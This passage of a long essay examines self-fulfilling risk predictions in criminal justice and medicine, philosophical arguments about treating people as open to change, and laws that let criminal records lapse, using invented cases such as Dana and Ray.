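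His general method starts from algorithms that forecast one case at a time and keep their errors from accumulating, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. A developer runs such an algorithm on real cases, saves the predictor from every round, and then scores each new person with a saved predictor picked at random. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. The guarantee can cover many subgroups at once, and it holds however the outcome responds to the score, even if the response is abrupt. But the score must not affect the person's recorded features, so the method doesn't cover cases where people change their answers to get a better score.

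So Morgenstern was wrong about whether such forecasts exist, but Perdomo also shows that they can be worth very little. He imagines an outcome that almost follows the forecast. The true rate is one percentage point higher than the published figure if that figure is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% passes every smooth test of calibration. Yet everyone gets practically the same score, so the forecast explains none of the variation in who has the outcome. Its squared error is about 0.25, as bad as a forecast can be in this case. A forecaster who announced 0% would see the outcome in 1% of people and have an error of 0.01.

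A forecaster who announced 100% would also have an error of 0.01, because 99% of people would have the outcome. If the outcome is reoffending, the squared error is the same for a town where almost nobody reoffends as for one where almost everybody does.

### How a risk tool could produce the offending it predicts

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) argue that a risk score could help bring about the crime it predicts through steps that already exist in real courts. They begin with a made-up defendant, Terrell, who is 18 and has no record when the police arrest him for possessing drugs with intent to supply. A tool rates his risk of violent reoffending as high, and the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum of five years. In prison a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release he shoots a man for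 the gang. The tool's prediction was correct, but Terrell would probably never have met the gang if the judge had given him probation.

This account holds only if scores influence sentences. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point to the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors in Wisconsin accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, along with a warning not to use them to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The judge nevertheless cited the scores as one reason for ruling out probation. When Loomis objected, the court replied that it would have passed the same sentence without considering them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that the court should instead have asked whether it would have passed the same sentence if the scores had been low.

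The story also depends on prison making people more likely to offend. They cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who didn't, though how large this effect is, and for whom, is a separate empirical question.

If both links hold, the usual way of validating a tool can mislead. One of their examples is a prejudice against people with blue hair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges imprison 80 of every 100 defendants with blue hair and 20 of every 100 others, and that 50% of people reoffend after prison and 25% after probation, whatever their hair. Then 45 of the 100 with blue hair reoffend (80 × 50% + 20 × 25%), against 30 of the 100 others. A developer looking at these records would find that blue hair predicts reoffending, and this would stay true for as long as judges relied on the tool. Only a comparison within each type of sentence would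 show that hair makes no difference.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no tool whose developers had made this correction. The statisticians behind an early version of the English reconviction scale acknowledged in 1998 that their method ignored any effect of the sentence. The makers of COMPAS say that the scale strongly influenced their work.

A prediction can also come true in the records without any change in behaviour. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes effects on the thing predicted from effects on how people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder work, so the pupil learns more, or may mark more generously. A probation officer who expects Dana to fail might put her under so much pressure that she does, or might watch her closely enough to notice breaches that others get away with.

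*Making a Murderer* shows that scores could produce crime, but it doesn't identify a real case in which one did. Comparing people within each type of sentence is only a first step, as Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept. If judges imprison people who seem more dangerous for unrecorded reasons, prison will look more harmful than it is. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't want a moratorium on risk tools, because a judge's private hunch can also be self-fulfilling, and a tool can at least be examined. They ask developers for a separate forecast for each possible sentence. Dana's might be 35% after prison and 20% after a community sentence. If someone's two figures were the same, the judge would have more reason to think that the score reflected something about that person.

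### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

Doctors face a version of the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

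With invented figures and two groups of equal size, the result might look like this.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | Treated, 60% survive | Treated, 60% survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | Treated, 40% survive | Untreated, 20% survive |
| Ranking score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Acting on a model's predictions can harm patients yet make the model look better, by widening the gap in outcomes that it predicts. The reverse can also happen. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model ranks patients less well. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw the model.

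van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result about calibration. If a model is calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one.

In the table, a calibration check after deployment would reveal an error, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. After retraining, the model would predict 20%, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the forecast would be calibrated from then on. So when a government finds that tools officials have used for years are well calibrated, as the Ministry of Justice did, it has learned little about whether using them does good or harm.

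Some self-fulfilling predictions in medicine leave no survivors who could show that the prediction was wrong. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, consider patients in a coma from whom doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. The patient then dies, so the prediction comes true whether or not it was a mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that doctors fail to learn even when the patient would have died anyway, because the prediction still determined how the patient died.

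*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants below that threshold. Over the years the machines improve enough that some of these patients could survive, but nobody finds out because none of them gets the treatment. The same could happen to people with criminal records. If employers refuse everyone with a high risk score, no evidence can build up that such people now do well at work.

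### Finding out what a prediction did

We can judge a prediction by its effects only if we know what they are. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why ordinary data often can't reveal them. Most tools calculate a person's score from their features by a fixed rule, so two people with identical features always get the same score. If people with Dana's features often reoffend, the features or the score may be responsible, and no comparison within the data can separate the two.

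They identify three situations in which it is possible. In the simplest, the scores contain some randomness, so similar people get different scores. An experiment at an American primary school worked this way. Researchers told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen more than their classmates'.

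Grouping scores into bands, such as the four risk bands in English probation, can also help show whether a score affects reoffending. People just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, but officials treat them differently, so a jump in reoffending at the cut-off suggests that the band has an effect. This is weaker evidence about people far from the cut-off. A complicated model may also produce scores that vary with people's features in ways that their real risk has no reason to. If reoffending varies in the same ways, the score is probably a cause.

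All three methods need a record of the score each person received. Developers who keep only features and outcomes discard the evidence of what their tool did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend going further and running a trial that gives some doctors, chosen at random, access to the model and then compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. A court system could run the same kind of trial with judges.

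### Choosing among predictions by their outcomes

According to this view, when more than one prediction would come true, the developer should choose the one with the better outcome. In the example of Dana's job, that means a score of 0.3. The developer can choose this score without believing that Dana has changed or is about to, because treating her as employable makes her fairly safe to employ. In Perdomo's framework, a developer can build this aim into the loss, for instance by counting new offences as well as errors.

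This doesn't mean that scores should always be low, since a high score sometimes brings help, as in the schools. Low scores can also cause harm when people believe them. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes a pneumonia case in which seemingly accurate predictions of low risk are self-defeating because they mislead triage decisions. Something similar would happen if Dana's risk were low only because she saw a probation officer every week, and the probation service cancelled the meetings because of her low score.

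Judging a prediction by what it brings about could justify dishonest scores. It doesn't in the example of Dana's job, because 0.3 is true once the developer publishes it. In the earlier example it might, because zero leads to less crime than 0.4, the only score that comes true. A developer who published zero there would be telling employers something false, and employers might stop trusting the tool once they noticed that 20% of the people it cleared reoffended.

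*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) offers a better answer, which is to forecast the outcome of each possible action. Suppose a forecast of many Covid cases leads a government to impose distancing, which prevents them. No single forecast can be right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. For Dana, the honest forecast is "0.6 if she loses the job, 0.3 if she keeps it", which gives an official who wants less crime a reason to let her keep the job. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose the same idea, with a separate forecast for each possible sentence.

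Conditional forecasts need the right incentives, because paying for accuracy can reward a false forecast. Suppose again that losing the job would raise Dana's risk to 0.9, and that an official will let her keep it only if the forecast shows that keeping it lowers her risk. A forecasting firm is paid more when its squared error is smaller. If the firm reports honestly, she keeps the job and its expected error is 0.21. If it reports 0.9 whether or not she keeps the job, she loses the job and its expected error is 0.09. The false part of the forecast, her risk if she keeps the job, is never tested because she loses it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual payments for accuracy can't rule out such misreporting in general. One of their remedies is to make the forecaster's pay depend partly on how well things turn out for the person making the decision.

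They also assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. That assumption fails if Dana sees her score and becomes discouraged. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which people played repeated rounds of a choice game against an AI system that never updated its predictions. The players adapted their behaviour, and even an arbitrary prediction became more accurate. A laboratory game is very different from a criminal career, but the result suggests that a forecast can change the behaviour of the person it describes even if no official acts on it.

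A second worry is manipulation. If developers may choose predictions by their outcomes, they may choose outcomes that suit themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that a platform can push people's consumption towards whatever serves its objectives, and they discuss performative power, a measure of how far a firm can do this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a dispute over how to respond. Some people welcome a model's influence when it does good, while others want to model the influence and cancel it out. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, whose terms the review uses, finds neither position satisfactory, because the first lets values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits.

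The worry is serious, but developers can't avoid it by declining to choose. If they just retrain, they will still end up with one of Dana's two scores, and people will still lose or keep their jobs as a result. The important questions are who picks the outcome and whether anyone can challenge the choice. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, place new responsibilities on regulators and policy-makers as well as developers. The view is easier to apply to some systems than others. Almost everyone agrees that fewer burglaries would be better, provided that the count includes the risks to employers and possible victims. There is no such agreement about whether Dana should prefer wiring videos to cocktail videos, so a recommender that steered her towards the "better" taste would be much harder to defend.

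The effects may also be too small to matter. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that they vanish when a model only describes people, or when whoever makes the prediction has no power over them. If the true risk in the first example were 0.2 + 0.05 × score, retraining would settle at about 0.21 instead of 0.4, and the statistical view would lose little by ignoring the difference. But accuracy is a poor guide to whether an effect is small enough to ignore. When developers replace one model with another, the extra squared error from ignoring the effect grows with the square of its strength. An effect a tenth as strong adds only a hundredth as much error, but still does about a tenth as much harm to people. A validation study could easily miss one extra offence for every hundred people, which would mean 10,000 offences across a million people. Only measurement can settle whether real scores have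 effects even that large.

### Where the theory stands

Recent surveys suggest that the theory is much better for finding stable models than optimal ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, they would have to know how every alternative model would perform on the data that alternative would produce, including models nobody has used. Under some assumptions the stable model is close to the optimal one, but in general neither property implies the other. Fybish and Susnjak report that many methods now look for the optimal model directly, by estimating how people would respond or by trying out variations. They say the main difficulty is still that nobody knows the true response in advance.

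A developer who wants to learn whether a lower score would help Dana has to give lower scores to some people like her, and somebody may get hurt if the guess is wrong. Fybish and Susnjak point out that withholding a helpful intervention from a comparison group raises the same kind of problem. They suggest that organisations first rate how strongly a model is likely to influence its subjects and how serious the consequences would be, then use both ratings to decide how much intervention the model needs.

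*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for a stable point. It treats influence on people as a basic condition of all applied machine learning, one that calls for continuing work by institutions. That advice is vague, but it is relevant to a weakness in the standard mathematical framework, which assumes that the world has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, people in the framework respond to each new model as if it were the first ever used. If Dana's score is corrected from 0.6 to 0.3, her risk in the model falls to 0.3 at once. In life she would still have lost her job, and she would have a gap in her employment history to explain to the next employer. Some researchers have extended the framework so that the effects of earlier models persist, which brings it closer to what lock-in means for a person.

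## The view that people are owed openness to change whatever the evidence says

Dana might object to her score even if it were accurate and harmed nobody, because she finds it disrespectful to be seen as a set of odds. People who care only about accuracy or only about effects would see no merit in this complaint. Some philosophers take it seriously because they think we owe one another a kind of openness to change, even when a forecast is good.

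Ray, another invented person, is a harder case for their arguments than Dana. He has served eight years for armed robbery and asks a parole board to release him early under supervision. A tool that uses only his age, sex and criminal record estimates his risk of committing another violent offence within two years at 60%. The tool is well calibrated, so about 60 of every 100 people with his score do commit one. Ray tells the board that he has decided to live differently.

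The score is already consistent with that, since about 40 of the hundred will commit no such offence. If openness only meant admitting that Ray might change, every board member who understood the figure would have it. The philosophers want something more, but they disagree about what it is.

### Participants and objects of policy

Strawson's 1962 essay on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*, contrasts two attitudes we can take to other people. In the participant attitude, we expect goodwill from them and respond with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness depending on whether we get it. Someone who treads on my hand by accident may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I resent the contempt. In the objective attitude, we see a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We can still talk to people we see this way, and even negotiate with them, but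 we can only pretend to reason with them.

Strawson was writing about determinism, and the argument against risk scores extends his view. It assumes that ordinary adults can answer for what they do. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to such a person treats them as if they couldn't. A score encourages officials to take this attitude, because it presents Ray's future choice as an event that may happen to the public, like a flood. So officials who go by the score alone fail to treat him as a member of the moral community.

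Strawson's essay supports a weaker conclusion. He allows that we may take the objective attitude to a normal adult, perhaps temporarily, for reasons of policy or self-protection, and a parole decision involves both. The participant attitude also doesn't imply leniency. Strawson argues that when we blame and punish offenders, we withdraw some of our goodwill because we still see them as members of the moral community who have broken its demands. A board could therefore refuse Ray parole and still respect him, but not if it had settled the result from the score before the hearing, because its members would then only be pretending to reason with him.

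The distinction is awkward for parole, because keeping Ray in prison to punish him for the robbery fits the participant attitude better than keeping him there because of what he may do next, even if he spends the same number of years in the same cell.

Strawson also describes attitudes in between. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient, but the aim of the treatment is to make that suspension unnecessary. Probation officers could use risk scores in the same spirit if they were working towards being able to stop scoring someone.

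### Resolving against the odds

People often promise to do things they know they may well fail to do, such as giving up smoking. The philosopher Berislav Marušić discusses the puzzle this raises in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013). The promise seems insincere if the smoker believes the attempt may well fail, but believing that it will succeed seems irrational.

Marušić sets out his solution in *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with Richard Marshall. I can settle the question of what I will do either by predicting it from the evidence or by deciding it in light of what is worth doing. When the matter is up to me, I should decide, and if I predict my own choice instead, I am denying my freedom. But deciding outright to do something also involves believing that I will do it. So if I have good enough reasons to give up smoking, I can rationally believe that I will, even though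 the evidence shows a significant chance of failure.

He adds that it would be stupid to ignore the evidence, and that people should use it to judge how hard something will be to do. Suppose a runner has an 80% chance of winning a marathon place in a lottery and, if she wins one, an 80% chance of running. An onlooker would multiply the two and get 64%. The runner can't treat both figures that way, because she can plan to run *if* she wins a place, but it makes no sense to plan to run if she runs. She can use the second figure to judge how hard she must train. On this account, Ray should use his 60% to judge how hard it will be to stay out of trouble and plan accordingly, perhaps by moving away from the men he used to rob with.

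This gives Ray a way to think about himself, but the argument applies to the board only if other people may also take him at his word. Marušić thinks that we can believe someone's promise out of trust, and that trust is a different kind of reason from evidence. Ray's sister might believe him on this basis. The board is in a worse position to do so, because it barely knows him and would be risking other people's safety. Marušić also accepts that we must consider whether a person is trustworthy, and to do that the board would have to go back to Ray's record.

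In *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*, Kornblith argues that trust rests on evidence even between husband and wife. When his wife says she will be late for dinner, he believes her without stopping to review her record, but he believes her because she has been honest for decades. Viewing her objectively doesn't mean treating her as an object, since it is an objective fact that she has thoughts and reasons of her own.

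Kornblith's main example is Mary, who has failed several times to give up smoking and now promises Ibrahim that she will. Ibrahim asks why he should expect this time to be different. He has good reason to worry if she replies only that she is a person of integrity, but some reason for hope if she explains that making a promise strengthens her resolve, and that this has helped her keep other difficult promises. But to say this, she has to look at her own behaviour as an observer would. I think Kornblith's argument is the better one in the board's case. Ray will do better by explaining what he plans to do when an old friend rings with a job than by asking the board to set the odds aside.

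Philosophers also disagree about what Ray should promise. *Promising to Try* (D'Cruz and Kalef, 2015) argues that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise only to try. Marušić replies that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" rings hollow, because only the speaker's own choice could get in the way, whereas it makes sense to promise to try to be on time when the train may be late. Ray can promise outright not to rob anyone, but he can only promise to try to find work, because finding it doesn't depend on him alone.

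### Beliefs that wrong people

Rima Basu argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even before we act on it, a claim known as doxastic wronging. *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu 2021) distinguishes this from moral encroachment, the claim that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. If moral encroachment is true, we might need more evidence before believing something damaging about a person.

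The case for doxastic wronging starts from the fact that we care what others think of us as well as how they treat us. *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) gives the example of someone who believes other people are inferior because of their race or sex. The belief is an insult to them even if the believer respects all their rights and never lets them find out.

Marušić and White also explain why the idea is puzzling. Suppose it would be morally wrong of the board to believe that Ray will reoffend. That has no bearing on whether he will, so it looks like the wrong kind of reason for giving up the belief. One could answer that the belief is morally wrong because the evidence doesn't support it. But then the lack of evidence is already enough reason to give it up, and no moral reason is needed.

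Marušić and White respond to this problem by treating belief as part of how we relate to people. They discuss a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley* that the philosopher Miranda Fricker had used earlier. Marge suspects, correctly, that Ripley had something to do with her fiancé's disappearance, and she shows the fiancé's father a ring she found in Ripley's room. He answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker thinks he wrongs Marge because prejudice leads him to give her less credit than his evidence supports. Marušić and White think this leaves out what he owed to her. In their view, people who reason together are answerable to one another, and he failed to meet that standard.

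If a board listens to Ray for an hour and then tells him only that his score is 60%, it treats him much as the father treated Marge. The board doesn't have to believe Ray, but if it doesn't, it owes him a reason.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that the belief itself wrongs anyone. They grant that we may have related duties, such as hearing someone's explanation before forming a view of them, keeping an open mind, or putting more effort into gathering evidence. The dispute makes little practical difference to Ray, because both sides can say that he should get a proper hearing and neither view lowers his score. Moral encroachment doesn't help him much either. It might forbid the board to conclude outright that he *will* reoffend, but the board can refuse parole without concluding that, since a 60% risk may be enough.

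### Attending to how people have shaped their lives

A common complaint about scores is that they fail to treat people as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the duty to treat people as individuals on autonomy, since people partly make themselves through their choices. To respect Ray as an individual, the board must give reasonable weight to any relevant evidence it can get of how he has shaped his own life, and must not judge his future choices as if he were incapable of making them for himself. Eidelson rejects the reading that officials should never generalise from one person to another. That demand would be impossible to meet, because even "he has behaved well for eight years, so he will probably behave well outside" relies on how other people have turned out.

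This favours some inputs over others, though not always the ones that critics of risk scores expect. Ray's robbery conviction is clearly acceptable, since robbing someone was his choice, but the board can learn nothing from his age and sex about how he has used his freedom. The tool's main fault is that it has no input for the choices Ray made over eight years in prison, which the board can read about in his file.

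If the board reads the file, talks to Ray and still puts his risk at about 60%, it has done what Eidelson's account requires. The same would be true if the file showed two serious assaults and the board raised its estimate to 75%. The duty is to look at what people have done with their lives, including any changes for the worse.

### Trust that makes people trustworthy

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that trusting someone can help make them trustworthy. When we show hope in people, they may see what they could become and try to live up to it. It can therefore be reasonable to trust someone more than their record supports.

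McGeer's argument is related to the self-fulfilling score, and it depends on how people respond to trust. If the board's trust would cut Ray's risk from 60% to 45%, an accurate forecast conditional on that trust would already include the drop. If Ray tends to exploit trust, his risk might rise instead. The argument gives the board a good reason to find out what effect trust has, but it can't support a duty that holds regardless of the evidence.

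It is also unclear whether anyone can trust a person *because* trusting would do good. Marušić's *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* (2017) distinguishes reliance, which consists in action, from trust, which consists in belief. We can rely on people because it is worthwhile to do so, but the benefits of trusting someone don't make us believe them. The board could release Ray to give him something to live up to while its members privately expected him to fail.

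Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, makes a similar argument about friendship. Many people feel that loyalty requires them to believe that a friend accused of something serious is innocent, even when the evidence is against the friend. Soter argues for accepting the friend's innocence instead. Philosophers use "accepting" a claim to mean taking it as a premise in one's plans, which people can do without believing it. A supervising officer could plan Ray's first months on the assumption that he will succeed, and still keep the 60% in mind when deciding how often to see him.

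### Versions written for machines

The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt applies these ideas to software. She argues that no computation can capture the self, because people respond to how others describe them and can come to see themselves differently. Many profiles could fit the same life, so people should be able to contest the one a system uses. This is a good reason to be modest about what a profile contains, but it doesn't count against Ray's score, because the tool can predict how many of a hundred people will reoffend without capturing the self of any of them.

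*Beyond Our Behavior* (Greene and Shmueli, 2020) makes the related complaint that recommender profiles record what people do but omit the stories they tell about themselves. Searches for how to get a six-pack in 30 days and how to help end human suffering both count as requests for information, but most people would say the second reveals more about who they want to be. Greene and Shmueli propose that designers aim for "narrative accuracy", a fit between a person's own story and both the data and the recommendations. This would be useful for Dana, who could tell the platform that she is an electrician who no longer drinks. If she were fooling herself, the only harm would be some unwatched wiring videos. But Ray wants to get out of prison, so the board has to check his story.

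The philosopher Owen King argues that it is presumptuous for a system to attribute aims to a person because superficially similar people have them. A shop assistant who leads every man over 60 to the golf section does the same on a small scale. King also worries that people who follow recommendations based on such profiles will grow more alike. Ray's score is less presumptuous because it predicts what he may do, not what he wants. But a board member who told him "You'll want your old life back within a month" would be presuming a great deal about what he wants.

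Van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues (2012), in *FuturICT*, connect openness with privacy. When others have information about us, their judgements put pressure on us to remain the person they expect. People need some freedom from this pressure to try out new ways of living and undo earlier choices about who they are. Data protection laws help, in their view, by requiring consent before anyone processes information that bears on a person's identity, so that others cannot define it for them. Requiring consent makes sense for a shop or a streaming platform, but it can't work for parole, because the people with the worst records would have the most reason to refuse.

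Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, starts from discrimination law, which protects some characteristics partly because people can't change them. AI systems sort people into groups that the law doesn't protect, such as dog owners or sad teenagers, and into groups that have no name at all, defined by something like the way they move a mouse. Someone could in principle leave such a group, but in practice they are stuck in it. Wachter gives five reasons for this:

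- opacity, where people can't see the criteria;
- vagueness, where they know too little about the criteria to act on them;
- instability, where the criteria keep shifting;
- involuntariness and invisibility, where the system uses signals that people give off without choosing or noticing;
- the lack of a social concept, where nobody has an ordinary idea of what the group is.

As a remedy, Wachter proposes asking whether people have control over the criteria and can steer their path in life. For example, a pupil who knows that a university wants good grades can work to get them.

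Ray's tool partly meets this standard. Its criteria are stable and he can read them, so nothing about it is *artificially* immutable. But he can't change his past convictions or age faster, so he has nothing to work towards. Adding inputs that he can influence would give him some control, even if they improved the forecast as little as they did in the Swedish data. Instability is a problem for recommenders too, because Dana couldn't steer a system that rewrote her profile every few days, even though it might look open to change.

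Slavkovik and colleagues make the most direct complaint, that the model of you won't change "if you decide to change your life". Marušić's account explains why this feels insulting. A person who makes a decision takes it to settle what will happen, while the system treats it as at most one more piece of data.

Ray's decision to change should at least count as evidence, and we can work out how much it would tell us. Suppose that 90% of the prisoners who will stay out of trouble tell the board that they have decided to change, and so do 80% of those who will reoffend. Of 100 people with Ray's score, 36 of the 40 who will stay out of trouble say it (40 × 90%), and so do 48 of the 60 who will reoffend (60 × 80%). The risk for someone who says it is 48 ÷ 84, or 57%, only slightly below the 60% for everyone with his score. Suppose that Ray has also acted on his decision by finishing a demanding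 two-year course, which half of those who will stay out of trouble finish (20 people) and only a fifth of those who will reoffend (12 people). Using the course alone, the risk is 12 ÷ 32, or about 38%. So a system loses little accuracy by ignoring announcements, at least where people have a motive to make them, but it may lose a lot by ignoring what people do about their decisions.

### The people who might be harmed

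None of the arguments so far shows that the board must release Ray. Of 100 prisoners with his score, about 60 will commit a violent offence within two years if released. If the board keeps all 100 in prison, the other 40 or so lose more years of their lives, though they would have committed no such offence. The board also owes concern to the future victims, who won't be at the hearing. Strawson himself says that we demand goodwill on behalf of everyone as well as for ourselves.

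The burden that openness places on other people matters, and it varies a good deal. Giving Ray a hearing, reasons, a date for the next review and a statement of what would change the board's mind burdens the public very little, so the board could owe him these things whether his risk is 60% or 95%. But other people bear the danger if he is released, and I can't see how a duty to release someone could hold whatever the evidence.

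A board that wants to take a chance on Ray can show mercy in its decision without changing the forecast, as an employer could with Dana. If it normally releases people whose risk is below 50%, it could raise the cut-off to 65% for prisoners who have worked hard to change. The public could then see how much risk the board had accepted on its behalf.

### Who owes the duty

One might object that this discussion is confused, because software isn't a participant in any relationship. That seems right about risk scores, since a score has no ill will toward Ray for him to resent. An AI assistant is a less obvious case, because Dana does talk things over with it. But she can complain about an outdated note without deciding whether the assistant can wrong her, because its developers chose how it keeps notes and can answer her.

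The objection is also weaker than it seems. Slavkovik and colleagues observe that an institution can't meet a person directly and has to act through a model of them. If using a model released an institution from its duties, any government department could avoid its duties by buying software to model people.

The duty therefore falls on people, divided roughly by what each of them controls. The only thing we can require of the model itself is accuracy. Its designers decide whether it has inputs that can change, whether old entries carry dates, and whether the person can see the criteria and add evidence. The officials who use it decide whether to hear the person, where to set the cut-off and what reasons to give. Either group can defeat the other's efforts. A conscientious board can do little with a tool that hides its criteria, and a box for new evidence is useless if no official reads what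 is entered there.

### Forgiving and forgetting

The person who said that computers don't understand redemption may have been asking for forgiveness, which is easy to confuse with forecasting and deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* reports that most philosophers think forgivers still judge that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer had no good excuse, but no longer hold it against them. Forgetting is not the same as forgiving, because a victim who has lost all memory of a robbery has nothing left to forgive, though someone can forgive first and forget later.

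The dominant view is that we can forgive people only for what they have done or are doing, not for what they may do next. So the shopkeeper whom Ray robbed could forgive him completely and still agree that his risk is 60%. Many philosophers also think forgiving someone doesn't require resuming a relationship with them, so a victim can forgive a dangerous repeat offender and still keep away from him.

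Philosophers disagree about who can forgive. Many say that only the victim can, while others include people with a suitable connection to the victim or the wrongdoer. A parole board is unlikely to qualify on either view. It can offer something closer to official mercy, which requires holding the right office and can spare a person punishment whether or not the victim has forgiven them.

Software can't forgive Ray either, but an institution can easily delete his file. Deleting it wouldn't express a judgement that the robbery was wrong, or that anyone has stopped holding it against him. It would also erase the record of the eight years in which he changed, if he did. Ray might still want the file deleted, because an employer who never learned of the robbery wouldn't need to forgive him for it.

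## The view that people should be able to leave their records behind

Everything so far that might have helped Ray or Dana depends on somebody's judgement. People who hold the fourth view would rather set a date when the record lapses, whether or not the person has changed. After that, employers, lenders and software would have to make their decisions without it.

### The case for a fixed date

The best-known version of the argument comes from the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, in his 2009 book *Delete*. He argues that for most of history, people forgot things unless they made an effort to remember them. Cheap storage has reversed this, so firms now keep information unless they make an effort to delete it. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006 an American border guard searched for his name online, found an article in which Feldmar mentioned taking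 LSD in the 1960s, and refused him entry. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people attach an expiry date to information when they save it, and that computers delete it on that date.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply the idea to AI systems that deal with customers. In ordinary relationships both sides forget most of what the other said, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. A firm's AI assistant can keep every word. If a customer disputes a refused loan, the firm can quote years-old conversations that the customer barely remembers. The argument is conceptual, and part of it supports a different remedy. Dorri and Zwick also propose giving the customer the same transcripts, which would end the imbalance without deleting anything. Deletion is needed only if people should also be protected from having old conversations brought up at all.

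The OpenGlobalRights opinion piece *Remember me not* calls for a right to "algorithmic forgettability". It argues that permanent records burden young people most, because they leave traces online before they can understand the consequences.

A fixed date also has practical advantages. Dana can't lose out because a model was badly calibrated or because she is nervous in interviews. She knows the date in advance and can plan for it.

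Any fixed date for clearing records is wrong for almost everybody. With a seven-year term, someone who changed after one year waits six more unnecessarily, and someone who will reoffend in year eight gets the same clean slate. Defenders can reply that a voting age is just as crude. Some 16-year-olds would vote more wisely than some 40-year-olds, but most of us prefer an arbitrary birthday to having an official test each voter's wisdom. That reply is weaker when a mistake could injure somebody else, which is one reason these laws usually make exceptions for certain jobs or offences.

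### How existing rules work

Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a set time. In England and Wales, under rules in force since October 2023, a community order is normally spent on the day it ends. A prison sentence of up to a year is spent one year after it ends, a sentence of between one and four years is spent four years after it ends, and a longer sentence is spent seven years after it ends. Sentences of more than four years for serious violent, sexual or terrorist offences never become spent. A new conviction during the waiting period can extend it.

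Once a conviction is spent, the person can leave it out when an ordinary employer asks about their record, and the employer may not refuse to hire them because of it. If Dana lives in England, most employers can no longer hold her burglary conviction against her. They will always be able to hold Ray's armed robbery conviction against him because of the length of his sentence.

The Act restricts who may use a record without destroying it. The police keep the entry, employers hiring for sensitive work such as childcare can still learn of some spent convictions, and criminal courts can take spent convictions into account. So if a court convicted Dana again, a burglary she doesn't have to mention to an employer could still raise her reconviction score.

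Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* that American federal law restricts the firms that sell information. For jobs that pay less than $75,000 a year, the Fair Credit Reporting Act bars background-check companies from reporting a charge that ended without a conviction if it was filed more than seven years ago. Federal law lets them report convictions forever, though some states, including Maryland, limit those too for lower-paid jobs. The Act also generally requires credit bureaus to drop unpaid debts after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. It doesn't apply to employers who search court records directly.

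Other American laws seal the court record itself. In many states people have to apply for this, but Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Law of 2018 made sealing automatic for charges that hadn't led to a conviction. The first round of sealing left out people with unpaid fines and fees, so the wait was not quite the same for everyone.

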